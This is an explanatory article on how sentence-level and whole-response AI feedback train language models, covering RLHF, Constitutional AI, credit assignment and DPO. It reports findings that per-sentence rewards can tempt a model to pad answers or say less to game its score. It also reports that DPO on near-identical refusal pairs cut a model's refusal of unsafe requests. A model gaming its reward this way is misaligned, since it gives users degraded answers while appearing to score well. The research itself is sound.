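# Fine-grained and coarse-grained AI feedback for aligning language models

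## What makes feedback fine-grained or coarse-grained?

Language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of existing text, then adjust it using judgements of its own outputs. People once supplied all of these judgements, but now they often come from another AI model, or from the same model in a second role, and are called AI feedback. Feedback can be coarse-grained, such as one rating for a whole response, or fine-grained, such as a separate verdict on each sentence.

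A small case shows the difference. Someone asks a model which three gases are most common in Earth's atmosphere, and the model answers in five sentences:

1. Earth's atmosphere is a layer of gases that gravity holds in place.
2. The most common gas is nitrogen, at about 78 per cent of dry air.
3. Oxygen comes second, at about 21 per cent.
4. Carbon dioxide comes third, at about 1 per cent.
5. These figures leave out water vapour, whose share varies with the weather.

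Sentence four is false. The third most common gas is argon, at about 0.9 per cent, and carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04 per cent. The other four sentences are correct.

A judge, either a person or an AI model, could react to this answer in at least six ways. The reactions differ in location (which part of the text the judge assesses), criterion (which quality the judge considers), degree (how finely the judge grades that quality) and explanation (whether the judge gives a reason or a remedy).

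| Feedback | Location | Criterion | Degree | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | Whole answer | Overall quality | Good or bad | None |
| 6 out of 10 | Whole answer | Overall quality | Ten-point scale | None |
| Preference for a second answer, which is shorter and names argon | Whole answer | Overall quality | Better or worse | None |
| Accuracy 4 out of 10, completeness 9 out of 10 | Whole answer | Two separate qualities | Ten-point scale for each | None |
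| A mark of "false" on sentence four | One sentence | Factual accuracy | True or false | None |
| "The third most common gas is argon, not carbon dioxide" | One phrase | Factual accuracy | Ungraded | The right fact |

Label granularity is the size of the unit that a judgement covers. Whole-response feedback is one rating of a complete response or one preference between two responses, while per-sentence feedback is a separate verdict on each sentence. If only the fourth sentence of a five-sentence response is faulty, a thumbs-down covers all five sentences, but a mark on the fourth covers only the faulty one. Researchers also collect judgements on single tokens, on phrases and, where a response is a chain of reasoning, on each step.

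Splitting a rating by criterion adds a different kind of information. From "accuracy 4, completeness 9", a developer can tell that the answer has factual errors, but not which facts are wrong. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which uses the same question about gases as an example, treats location and criterion separately, calling them "density" and "error category". Its human annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text in parts of sentences and false or unverifiable claims in whole sentences, but recorded missing information only for the answer as a whole, since an omission has no location. If the answer had left out oxygen, every remaining sentence could have been true, leaving the annotators nothing to mark. This is one reason developers also use rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria against which a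 judge checks a whole response.

Degree is the detail most often lost between collecting feedback and training on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version that rules out ties. Several projects collected such graded preferences and then reduced them to a plain choice of A or B. Preferences are also relative, unlike the other kinds of feedback. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative. The judge who preferred the shorter answer may have chosen it because it named argon or because it was shorter, and the label is the same in both cases.

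A written correction shows what the sentence should have been, which a score cannot do. Wu and colleagues also collected corrections, asking annotators to rewrite each answer to remove the errors they had marked. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, order training methods by how much of a judge's wording they keep, from training on the full written critique, through scores for each step of reasoning, to a single preference between two responses. The ordering is useful, but it combines wording with location, and a method can be fine-grained in one respect and coarse in the rest. Step scores keep the location of an error but discard the wording, while a critique such as "the figures are unreliable" doesn't identify which figures are wrong.

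### How a judgement becomes training

Labels affect a language model only when a training algorithm uses them. The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), divides into three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate good example responses. They then collect preferences between pairs of the model's responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy.

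*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains that the middle stage exists because people find it much easier to pick the best of several responses than to write a good one. But training requires scores for far more responses than anyone could compare by hand, so a reward model supplies them automatically by predicting the judge's choices. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a single number.

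Preferences are choices, and the reward model has to return numbers. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

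If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. If the argon answer has a reward of 2 and the carbon dioxide answer a reward of 1, the formula predicts that the judge will prefer the argon answer about 73 per cent of the time; a gap of 2 raises this to about 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible under the formula. Adding ten to every reward would leave all the predictions unchanged, so preferences determine only the differences between rewards.

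A preference pair does not identify which sentence in a response is false. A reward model can still learn to penalise false sentences, because responses that contain them tend to lose across a large collection of pairs. But it has to separate that pattern from all the other differences between winning and losing responses, including length.

In the last stage, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in any one update. Without a constraint on drift from the starting model, this process tends to go wrong because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to the sort of responses that the judges compared. A policy that maximises its score may drift towards odd text that scores well but that people dislike.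 Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to the same text. They choose the penalty's weight to balance more reward against less drift.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues set out the derivation. For any reward function, the goal of "high reward, little drift" has one best policy, which is given by an exact formula. The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rearranging it shows that, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, a response's reward is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the trained model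 divided by its probability under the starting model. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. The judge's choice can then be predicted from the probabilities of the trained and starting models alone, and developers can fit this prediction directly to preference pairs. For the pair above, DPO raises the probability of the argon answer relative to that of the carbon dioxide answer, with the starting model as the baseline for both.

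### Label granularity and credit granularity

The unit that a judge assesses can differ in size from the unit to which the training algorithm applies a reward or penalty. The size of the rewarded unit is called credit granularity. People who write about "fine-grained feedback" often mean both sizes at once, and the two frequently do go together. In ordinary RLHF, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the reward model returns one number for the complete response, and the algorithm attaches that number to the last token and zero to every earlier token, so the label and the credit are both coarse. In their own method, a reward model returns a number for each sentence, and the algorithm attaches it to the last token of that sentence. For the answer about gases, a penalty would arrive at the end of sentence four and rewards at the ends of the other sentences.

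Labels can also be finer-grained than the signal used in training. Suppose a judge checks all five sentences of an answer and finds one false, and the developer converts the result into a score of 0.8. The judge labeled each sentence, but the training algorithm receives a single number for the whole answer, which doesn't identify the false sentence. The same information is lost when a developer counts the false sentences in two answers and passes only the winner and the loser to DPO.

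Coarse judgements can also be used to produce fine-grained rewards. In an experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, a widely used detector that returns one score for whatever text it receives. They queried it after every sentence, each time with all the text so far, and used the fall in toxicity since the previous query as the reward for the new sentence. This method requires several queries for each response.

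A claim that finer feedback helps can mean that the judge found more by looking at smaller pieces, or that the algorithm made better use of what the judge found. An experiment that changes both at once can't separate the two effects.

### From human labels to AI labels

RLHF needs at least tens of thousands of human preferences. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes the first large documented project to replace some of them with AI judgements. The researchers aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they provided human guidance on harm through short written principles, called the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

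Their method had two stages. In the first, a model trained to be helpful, but not to be harmless, answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers then had the model criticise its answer using a principle and rewrite it. They repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, drawing at random from 16 principles, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model produced two responses to each prompt. The researchers gave both responses and one principle to a separate feedback model and asked it, as a multiple-choice question, which response was less harmful. They mixed the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a reward model to the mixture and continued as in RLHF.

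AI feedback thus came both with and without explanations from the start. In the first stage, the model wrote critiques in which it could point to the offending passage and explain what was wrong with it. The second-stage comparisons covered whole responses and included no reasons, but they were fine-grained in degree, because Bai and colleagues recorded the probability the feedback model gave each option and not just its choice. When the feedback model was allowed to reason in writing before choosing, those probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 per cent to offset the overconfidence.

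The wider practice took its name, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), from these comparisons, and its low cost was a large part of its appeal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI preference label cost about \$0.06 and a human one \$0.67, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI judge. The gap has since widened, with Lambert giving 2026 prices of \$1 to more than \$10 for a human preference and less than \$0.01 for an AI one.

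These prices matter more for per-sentence feedback than for whole-response feedback, because the number of verdicts grows with the length of the response. In the project by Wu and colleagues, a worker needed about six minutes to mark the errors in one answer, roughly the time it took to compare four answers in all six possible pairs. If a verdict on one sentence cost as much as a whole preference label, then at the 2023 prices, checking all five sentences of the answer about gases would cost \$3.35 with people and \$0.30 with an AI model. The AI model's total is less than half the price of one human preference label. This estimate is crude and probably overstates the AI model's cost, because the model can return all five verdicts after a single reading.

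Cheap AI labels became useful only once models could judge reliably, which Lambert dates to models of the class of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023. He considers earlier models too erratic to supervise training data. UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI ratings from the same year, then became a common source of preference pairs for DPO. AI feedback is now a default part of training. Anthropic has described using its constitution for both self-critique and AI preferences when training its Claude models, and Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the January 2026 version is still used to generate training data and rank responses. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the proportions of human and AI labels behind the latest models are not public. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are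 noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but more biased, and buying more labels does not average out bias.

Locating errors has become more important as responses have grown longer. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its model Composer 2.5 on runs that can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a single reward at the end gives little indication of which decision helped or hurt. In Lambert's simplified description, a judge model checks each run against a list of common bugs and inserts a written hint where one occurs. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that follow, and training then moves the model, token by token, towards those probabilities without the hint.

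## How does a score for one sentence change what a model learns?

Reinforcement learning changes a language model by making some of the tokens it wrote more likely and others less likely. The size and direction of each change depend on the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. In the simplest version of the algorithm, which *ARCA* (2026) sets out, a response $y$ of $T$ tokens moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

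$$g = \big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that would make token $y_t$ more likely after the text before it. $R$ is the reward, and the baseline $b$ estimates the expected reward for this prompt. Their difference, $R - b$, is the advantage. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average.

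### One advantage for the whole response

Suppose each of the five sentences in the answer about gases is 20 tokens long. A judge gives +1 to each true sentence and −1 to the false one, and the developer adds these scores into a single reward of 3. If 90% of the model's sentences are true, the average sentence scores 0.8 and the average five-sentence answer gets a reward of 4. The answer about gases therefore has an advantage of 3 − 4 = −1.

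That −1 multiplies all 100 tokens, so training makes the 80 tokens of the true sentences less likely along with the 20 tokens of the false one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to one prompt and compares each response's reward with a baseline, the group's average reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end, GRPO also gives every token of a response the same advantage. If one good step makes a response succeed, training therefore reinforces the preamble as much as that step.

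Whole-response training still works because the model writes many answers. The sentence about nitrogen appears in some answers that name argon and in others that name carbon dioxide. Training on the first group tends to make the nitrogen sentence more likely, and training on the second tends to make it less likely, so over many answers these effects mostly cancel. The penalty for the carbon dioxide sentence doesn't cancel, because it lowers the score of every answer that contains the sentence.

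*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes this by splitting a response's advantage into a contribution from each token. The same split works for sentences. Each true sentence scores 1 against an average of 0.8, so it contributes +0.2, while the false sentence contributes −1.8. The four true sentences and the false one add up to the response's advantage of −1. The first sentence contributes only +0.2, but it is updated with the full −1 because the other four sentences add −1.2. The paper's term for the part that comes from the others is "aliased credit".

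If errors in different sentences are independent, the part of a sentence's score that comes from the other sentences averages zero. A true sentence then receives +0.2 on average and a false one −1.8, which equal their own contributions. However, the other sentences add noise. In this example, the combined contribution of the other four has a standard deviation of 1.2, six times the +0.2 that a true sentence should get. Reducing the standard error of the average to 0.1 takes 144 answers containing that sentence. With fifty sentences per answer, the standard deviation is 4.2 and the same precision takes 1,764 answers. Giving each sentence only its own contribution would remove this source of noise.

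The noise can slow learning and can also make training collapse. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) finds that the variance of the update grows with the length of the response, as it does in a random walk, and that high variance can cause a sudden surge in update size, which precedes the collapse.

### A reward at the end of each sentence

The method of Wu and colleagues keeps the sentence scores separate. If there are $K$ reward models, and model $k$ divides the response into $L_k$ segments, then the reward for token $a_t$ is

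$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta\, d_t$$

Here $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$, so the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that token and 0 at every other. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives the segment, and $w_k$ is the weight the developer gives that model. The last term is the drift penalty, which applies at every token. In it, $d_t$ is the token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Each reward model can have its own segments, so one can score parts of sentences while another scores the whole answer.

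With a single factuality model of weight 1 and no drift penalty, tokens 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 of the example receive +1, +1, +1, −1 and +1. All the other tokens receive zero, but they still need credit. A token can affect only what comes at or after it, so reinforcement learning algorithms credit it with the sum of the rewards from its position onward. Without discounting, that sum is 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1 for tokens in the first through fifth sentences.

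Even though each sentence has its own reward, these sums are a poor guide to which sentence was wrong. The false sentence gets 0, which would leave it unchanged. The first sentence gets the most credit because it comes first. The third and fifth sentences get the same credit, although one comes before an error and the other after it.

PPO addresses this with a value model, a second network trained to predict the rewards still to come. If each sentence earns 0.8 on average, the correct predictions before the five sentences are 4.0, 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8. Subtracting them from the sums gives −1.0, −1.2, −1.4, −1.6 and +0.2. The fifth sentence is no longer penalized for the fourth's low score, but the first three still are.

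The formula that Wu and colleagues use can remove that blame as well:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the value model's forecast, where $s_t$ stands for the prompt and the text before token $t$. The numbers $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, both between 0 and 1, reduce the influence of later events. Each bracket is a surprise, meaning the reward that just arrived plus the new forecast minus the old one. If each sentence is one step and $\gamma = 1$, the surprises are +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −1.8 and +0.2. If $\lambda = 1$, each sentence receives the sum of the surprises from its position onward, which reproduces the −1.0, −1.2, −1.4, −1.6 and +0.2 above. If $\lambda = 0$, each sentence receives only its own surprise, so only sentence four gets a negative value. Low values of $\lambda$ make the credit more local and less noisy,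 but they depend more on the forecasts being right, which is not a safe assumption. In their experiment on toxic language, Wu and colleagues started the value model from a smaller network than the policy because memory was limited.

A good value model can locate the error within the sentence. The −1 arrives at token 80, but the value model's forecast of the reward should already drop when the language model writes "carbon dioxide", so those tokens receive most of the penalty.

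In principle, a perfect value model wouldn't need sentence rewards. If the only reward were the total of 3 at the end, a perfect forecast of that total would start at 4.0, rise to 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6 over the first three sentences, fall to 2.8 after the false one and finish at 3.0. The changes are again +0.2, +0.2, +0.2, −1.8 and +0.2. Sentence rewards help in practice because the value model has to learn its forecasts, and a −1 at the end of sentence four is much easier to learn from than a slightly low total at the end of the answer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single final reward is especially a problem for early tokens, whose advantages have the largest variance. This is true in the example if each token's advantage includes all later changes in the forecast. Even with perfect forecasts, the variance is then 1.8 at the first sentence and 0.36 at the last, because more of the answer is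 undecided at the start.

Per-sentence rewards also create an incentive around length that preferences don't. Adding one to the reward of every sentence favors longer answers, whereas raising every response's reward by the same amount changes nothing. If a true sentence scores +1 and a false one −1, the model can increase its reward by adding true but pointless sentences. If a true sentence scores 0 and a false one −1, an empty answer scores as well as a perfect one. Wu and colleagues' separate reward for completeness, which scores the whole answer, discourages such empty answers.

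### Credit that stays inside the sentence

Some methods don't use the forecasts and instead give each sentence's score directly to its own tokens. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that describe images. It divides each description into subsentences and checks every object mentioned against a list of what the image contains. One absent object makes the whole subsentence's score negative, so true claims can't offset it. A subsentence with no checkable objects gets a small penalty, and one whose objects are all present earns credit for them, mainly for new ones. Each subsentence's score becomes the advantage for all of its tokens and isn't shared with other subsentences.

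Long and colleagues chose this design so that a later false claim could not reduce the credit of an earlier true one. They found that when claims share an advantage, penalising false ones can teach a model to say less. The penalty also lowers the probability of the true claims beside them, and the model can easily avoid it by making fewer claims of any kind.

Strictly local credit gives an early sentence no credit or blame for its effect on later ones. Suppose the third sentence of the answer about gases had added, correctly, that plants make oxygen from water and carbon dioxide. Mentioning carbon dioxide there might make the model more likely to wrongly name it as the third gas in the fourth sentence. Local credit would still give the third sentence +1 every time, even if it made that error more common, while credit that includes later rewards would take the error into account. Local credit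 can also miss a benefit. A sentence that defines "dry air" may score little on its own but make the figures after it more accurate. Strictly local credit therefore suits independent errors, such as a wrong object in a list, better than it suits an argument, where sentences depend on earlier ones.

*Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, a compromise for reasoning. A model that scores steps finds the first incorrect step in a failed attempt, and training rewards everything before that step and penalises the rest. This makes sense where later steps build on the mistake, but in the answer about gases it would penalise the true fifth sentence. *Know When to Stop* adds that a single split can't represent an attempt that changes its answer several times.

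The table shows the credit that each rule gives to the tokens of each sentence. For VPPO it shows only the sign.

| Sentence | One advantage for all | Rewards from here on | Rewards from here on, minus forecast | Own surprise only ($\lambda = 0$) | Own score only | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | −1 | 3 | −1.0 | +0.2 | +1 | + |
| 2 (true) | −1 | 2 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +1 | + |
| 3 (true) | −1 | 1 | −1.4 | +0.2 | +1 | + |
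| 4 (false) | −1 | 0 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −1 | − |
| 5 (true) | −1 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1 | − |

### Difference rewards

All of this assumes a judge who scores sentences. Many reward models can only score a text from its beginning, so their output at the end of sentence four reflects sentences one to four together. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, get a score for the fourth sentence alone by subtraction. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the sentences of response $y$, the difference reward for sentence $i$ is

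$$\hat r(c_i) = r(x, c_1, \dots, c_i) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

This is the score after the sentence minus the score before it. Now give every sentence the same weight $w$ and add the rewards up. Each intermediate score appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w\,\hat r(c_i) = w\,\big(r(x, y) - r(x)\big)$$

The difference rewards add up to the whole-response score minus $r(x)$, the score of the prompt with no response. Because $r(x)$ is the same for every response to that prompt, it can't affect which response is best. The difference rewards move credit to different points in time, but they add no information about how good the whole response is. Qiu and colleagues point out that a sentence-level reward model with equal weights therefore reduces to an ordinary whole-response one, so they let the model learn unequal weights.

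Wu and colleagues also used difference rewards for toxicity. The sentence rewards for each answer added up to its whole-response reward minus a constant, and the same detector produced both kinds of reward. Toxicity fell faster with sentence rewards, and because the standard for what counts as toxic was the same, this is evidence only about the effect of assigning credit to individual sentences.

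Summing also limits the damage from bad intermediate scores. The difference rewards from sentence $i$ onward add up to $r(x,y) - r(x, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$, which is the final score minus the score of the text before sentence $i$. The second score is a baseline that doesn't depend on sentence $i$ or anything after it, so errors in it make training noisier but don't change the average update. An algorithm that gives each sentence only its own difference lacks this protection. Suppose a reward model scores the prompt at 0 and the growing answer at 2.5, −1, 4, 3.5 and 3. The differences are +2.5, −3.5, +5, −0.5 and −0.5. They still add up to 3, but the true sentence about nitrogen gets the largest penalty, −3.5.

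Standard reward models normally give erratic scores like these because developers train them only on their output at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested such models on pairs of responses, showing them only the first half of each. They picked the half from the better response between 48 and 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. On complete responses, the same models were right 84 to 94 per cent of the time. Nikulkov proposes training the intermediate scores to equal the expected final score given the text so far. A reward model with that property would also be a value model, and the differences between its successive scores would be the surprises worked out above.

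### Preference pairs that differ by one sentence

DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, has no rewards to place at the ends of sentences. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^+) - h(y^-)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the response has become since training began, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and DPO gives each token equal weight. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that a rejected response is rarely wrong throughout, yet DPO penalises its correct facts and calculations along with its mistakes.

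Developers can make the feedback more local by changing the preference pairs without changing the training algorithm. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they disliked and had the model rewrite these one at a time. Each version and the next formed a preference pair that differed by one edit. For the answer about gases, the rejected response would be the original, and the preferred one would differ only in its fourth sentence, which would name argon.

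*TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works out what DPO does with such a pair. In the first three sentences, both responses have the same 60 tokens after the same preceding text, so their terms in the loss cancel exactly and training does not directly affect these sentences. In the fourth sentence, training raises the probability of "argon" and lowers that of "carbon dioxide", as the developer intended. The fifth sentence, about water vapour, has the same words in both responses, but they follow "argon" in one and "carbon dioxide" in the other. The model therefore gives them slightly different probabilities, and their terms may not cancel. When they don't, training makes the sentence more likely after "argon" and less likely after "carbon dioxide", although nobody objected to it.

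It would be natural to expect these two pushes to balance. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show why they may not. Write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the directions in parameter space that make the preferred and the rejected response more likely. After one small step of DPO, the log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx C\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx C\big(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2\big)$$

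where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ is large when the two directions are similar, as they are for nearly identical responses. Suppose $\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ is 9, $\lVert g^-\rVert^2$ is 16 and the inner product is 11. With $C = 1$, the preferred response changes by −2 and the rejected one by −5. The gap between them has grown by 3, so the loss has fallen and training appears to be going well, but the model has become less likely to write *either* answer.

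Yuan and colleagues prove that when two responses differ by one token in the middle, training leaves the probability of the preferred response's tokens unchanged before that point, raises it at the changed token and lowers it afterward, to first order. The longer the shared text after the change, the more probability the whole response loses. The proof assumes that the model is at least as confident of the later tokens after the preferred version as after the rejected one. Less confident predictions produce larger gradients, so the rejected response pushes the probability of these tokens down more than the preferred response pushes it up. A small experiment with GPT-2 fitted the prediction. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When the same word followed in both, the preferred response became less likely, and a longer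 shared ending made the fall larger.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the loss falls but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too. The lost probability goes to other text. This is harmless if that text is about as good, such as the same correct answer in other words, but the text can also be much worse. When Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They attribute this to the geometry of the vectors that models use to represent words. Training moves the model along the difference between the preferred and rejected vectors. Subtracting one near-synonym from another removes much of their shared meaning, and what remains may point towards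 an unrelated or opposite word.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request in a set, and used another model to label which responses were refusals. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Its refusal rate on the unsafe requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

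Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from two standard preference datasets and found that a measure based on the model's internal representations of the two responses predicted displacement, but edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not. The responses in those datasets were written separately, so this is weaker evidence about pairs that a developer makes by editing one sentence. CH-Wang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about such pairs. They found that DPO on their one-edit pairs could degenerate catastrophically, and they chose a variant of the loss designed for closely matched pairs.

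Once displacement begins, it also tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the preferred responses that had become less likely after one pass through a summarisation dataset. Under DPO, 99.99 per cent of them became even less likely in the second pass, compared with 10.91 per cent under an altered loss.

A common remedy is to add a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, as in ordinary imitation training. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, this prevented the drop in refusals, but removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations raised refusal rates further. Fodeh and colleagues apply such a term only to preferred tokens that the model finds unlikely. The term also helps with uncertain tokens before the edit, which DPO ignores because their terms cancel.

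Other remedies change the weight of each token. *TD-DPO* (2026) compares the two responses, then gives the edited tokens of the rejected one more weight and the shared tokens less. Matching words can miss the effect of context, so Dutulescu and colleagues compare gradients instead. They reduce the penalty on a rejected token if lowering its probability would also lower the probability of preferred responses. Across 11 benchmarks, their method scored 0.97 points higher on average than standard DPO. The advantage was larger at low values of $\beta$, where standard DPO got much worse and their method kept improving.

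Training can also leave out the shared ending. Dutulescu and colleagues describe Step-DPO, a method for reasoning tasks that finds the first wrong step in a solution, keeps the correct steps before it as part of the prompt, and compares only a correct and an incorrect continuation. For the answer about gases, the model would see the first three sentences and learn to continue with argon. This requires a person or a model to find the error first.

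## How much training data can step-level labels save in theory?

Finding the faulty step in every response takes more judging than rating each response once. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends partly on how many fewer responses a developer then needs, which theorists have worked out for a simplified problem. A response has $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The learner receives $n$ responses that an earlier model wrote, with either a reward for every step (process supervision) or one label for the whole response (outcome supervision). Theorists ask how large $n$ must be for the learner to find a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. An upper bound gives a number of responses that is enough for some algorithm, while a lower bound gives a number that every algorithm needs.

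### What the theorems assume

The theorems treat a response as a path through states. A state contains everything about the text so far that affects what can follow and what reward it earns, so two proofs that establish the same facts in different words can share a state. The theorems also assume that the learner starts with a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, that it has a correspondingly rich set of value forecasts, and that the labels are correct on average.

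The most important assumption is coverage, which means that the data contain the choices a good model would make. For a policy $\pi$ and data written by a model $\mu$, the step-level measure is

$$C(\pi) = \text{largest value of}\ \frac{P_\pi(\text{state, choice})}{P_\mu(\text{state, choice})}$$

where $P_\pi$ is the probability that a response written by $\pi$ reaches a given state at a given step and makes a given choice there, and $P_\mu$ is the same probability for $\mu$. If a good model makes some choice 80 per cent of the time and the data contain it 10 per cent of the time, $C$ is at least 8. If the data never contain it, $C$ is infinite and no kind of label guarantees success.

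Whole responses are far harder to cover than individual steps. Suppose a response consists of ten choices between two options, and the earlier model chose each option with equal probability. Each good choice appears in half the data, so $C$ is 2. A response with all ten good choices appears once in 1,024 responses, and with 30 choices it appears about once in a billion.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

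A label for the whole response seems to require coverage of whole responses, which would make outcome supervision exponentially more expensive. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that step-level coverage is enough. Their method splits the data in two. On one half, the learner looks for step rewards whose sums best match the whole-response labels. It then uses those estimates to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half and runs any algorithm designed for step rewards. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the estimated value of a policy differs from its true value by at most about

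$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of responses therefore grows as a power of $H$ and not exponentially.

The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 too high for a step in the first half of a response and 0.3 too low for a step in the second half. The total is right whenever both steps occur, but a new policy that takes only the first gets a score that is 0.3 too high. Jia and colleagues rule this out for states that are common in the data. Given the state at the midpoint, the steps before and after it vary independently, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the two halves. If the totals fit well, neither half's error can vary much. The error accumulated before a common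 state is therefore nearly the same however the response reached that state, and a policy that moves through common states cannot accumulate a large error. The states where this fails are rare in the data, and the new policy visits them at most $C$ times as often as they appear there.

This argument holds only if different responses pass through the same states. A language model's state is usually defined as the entire text so far, which only one sequence of tokens can produce. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage then becomes essentially the same as whole-response coverage, which removes the advantage. The theorem is therefore informative about language models only to the extent that different texts can count as the same state.

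### One more factor of H

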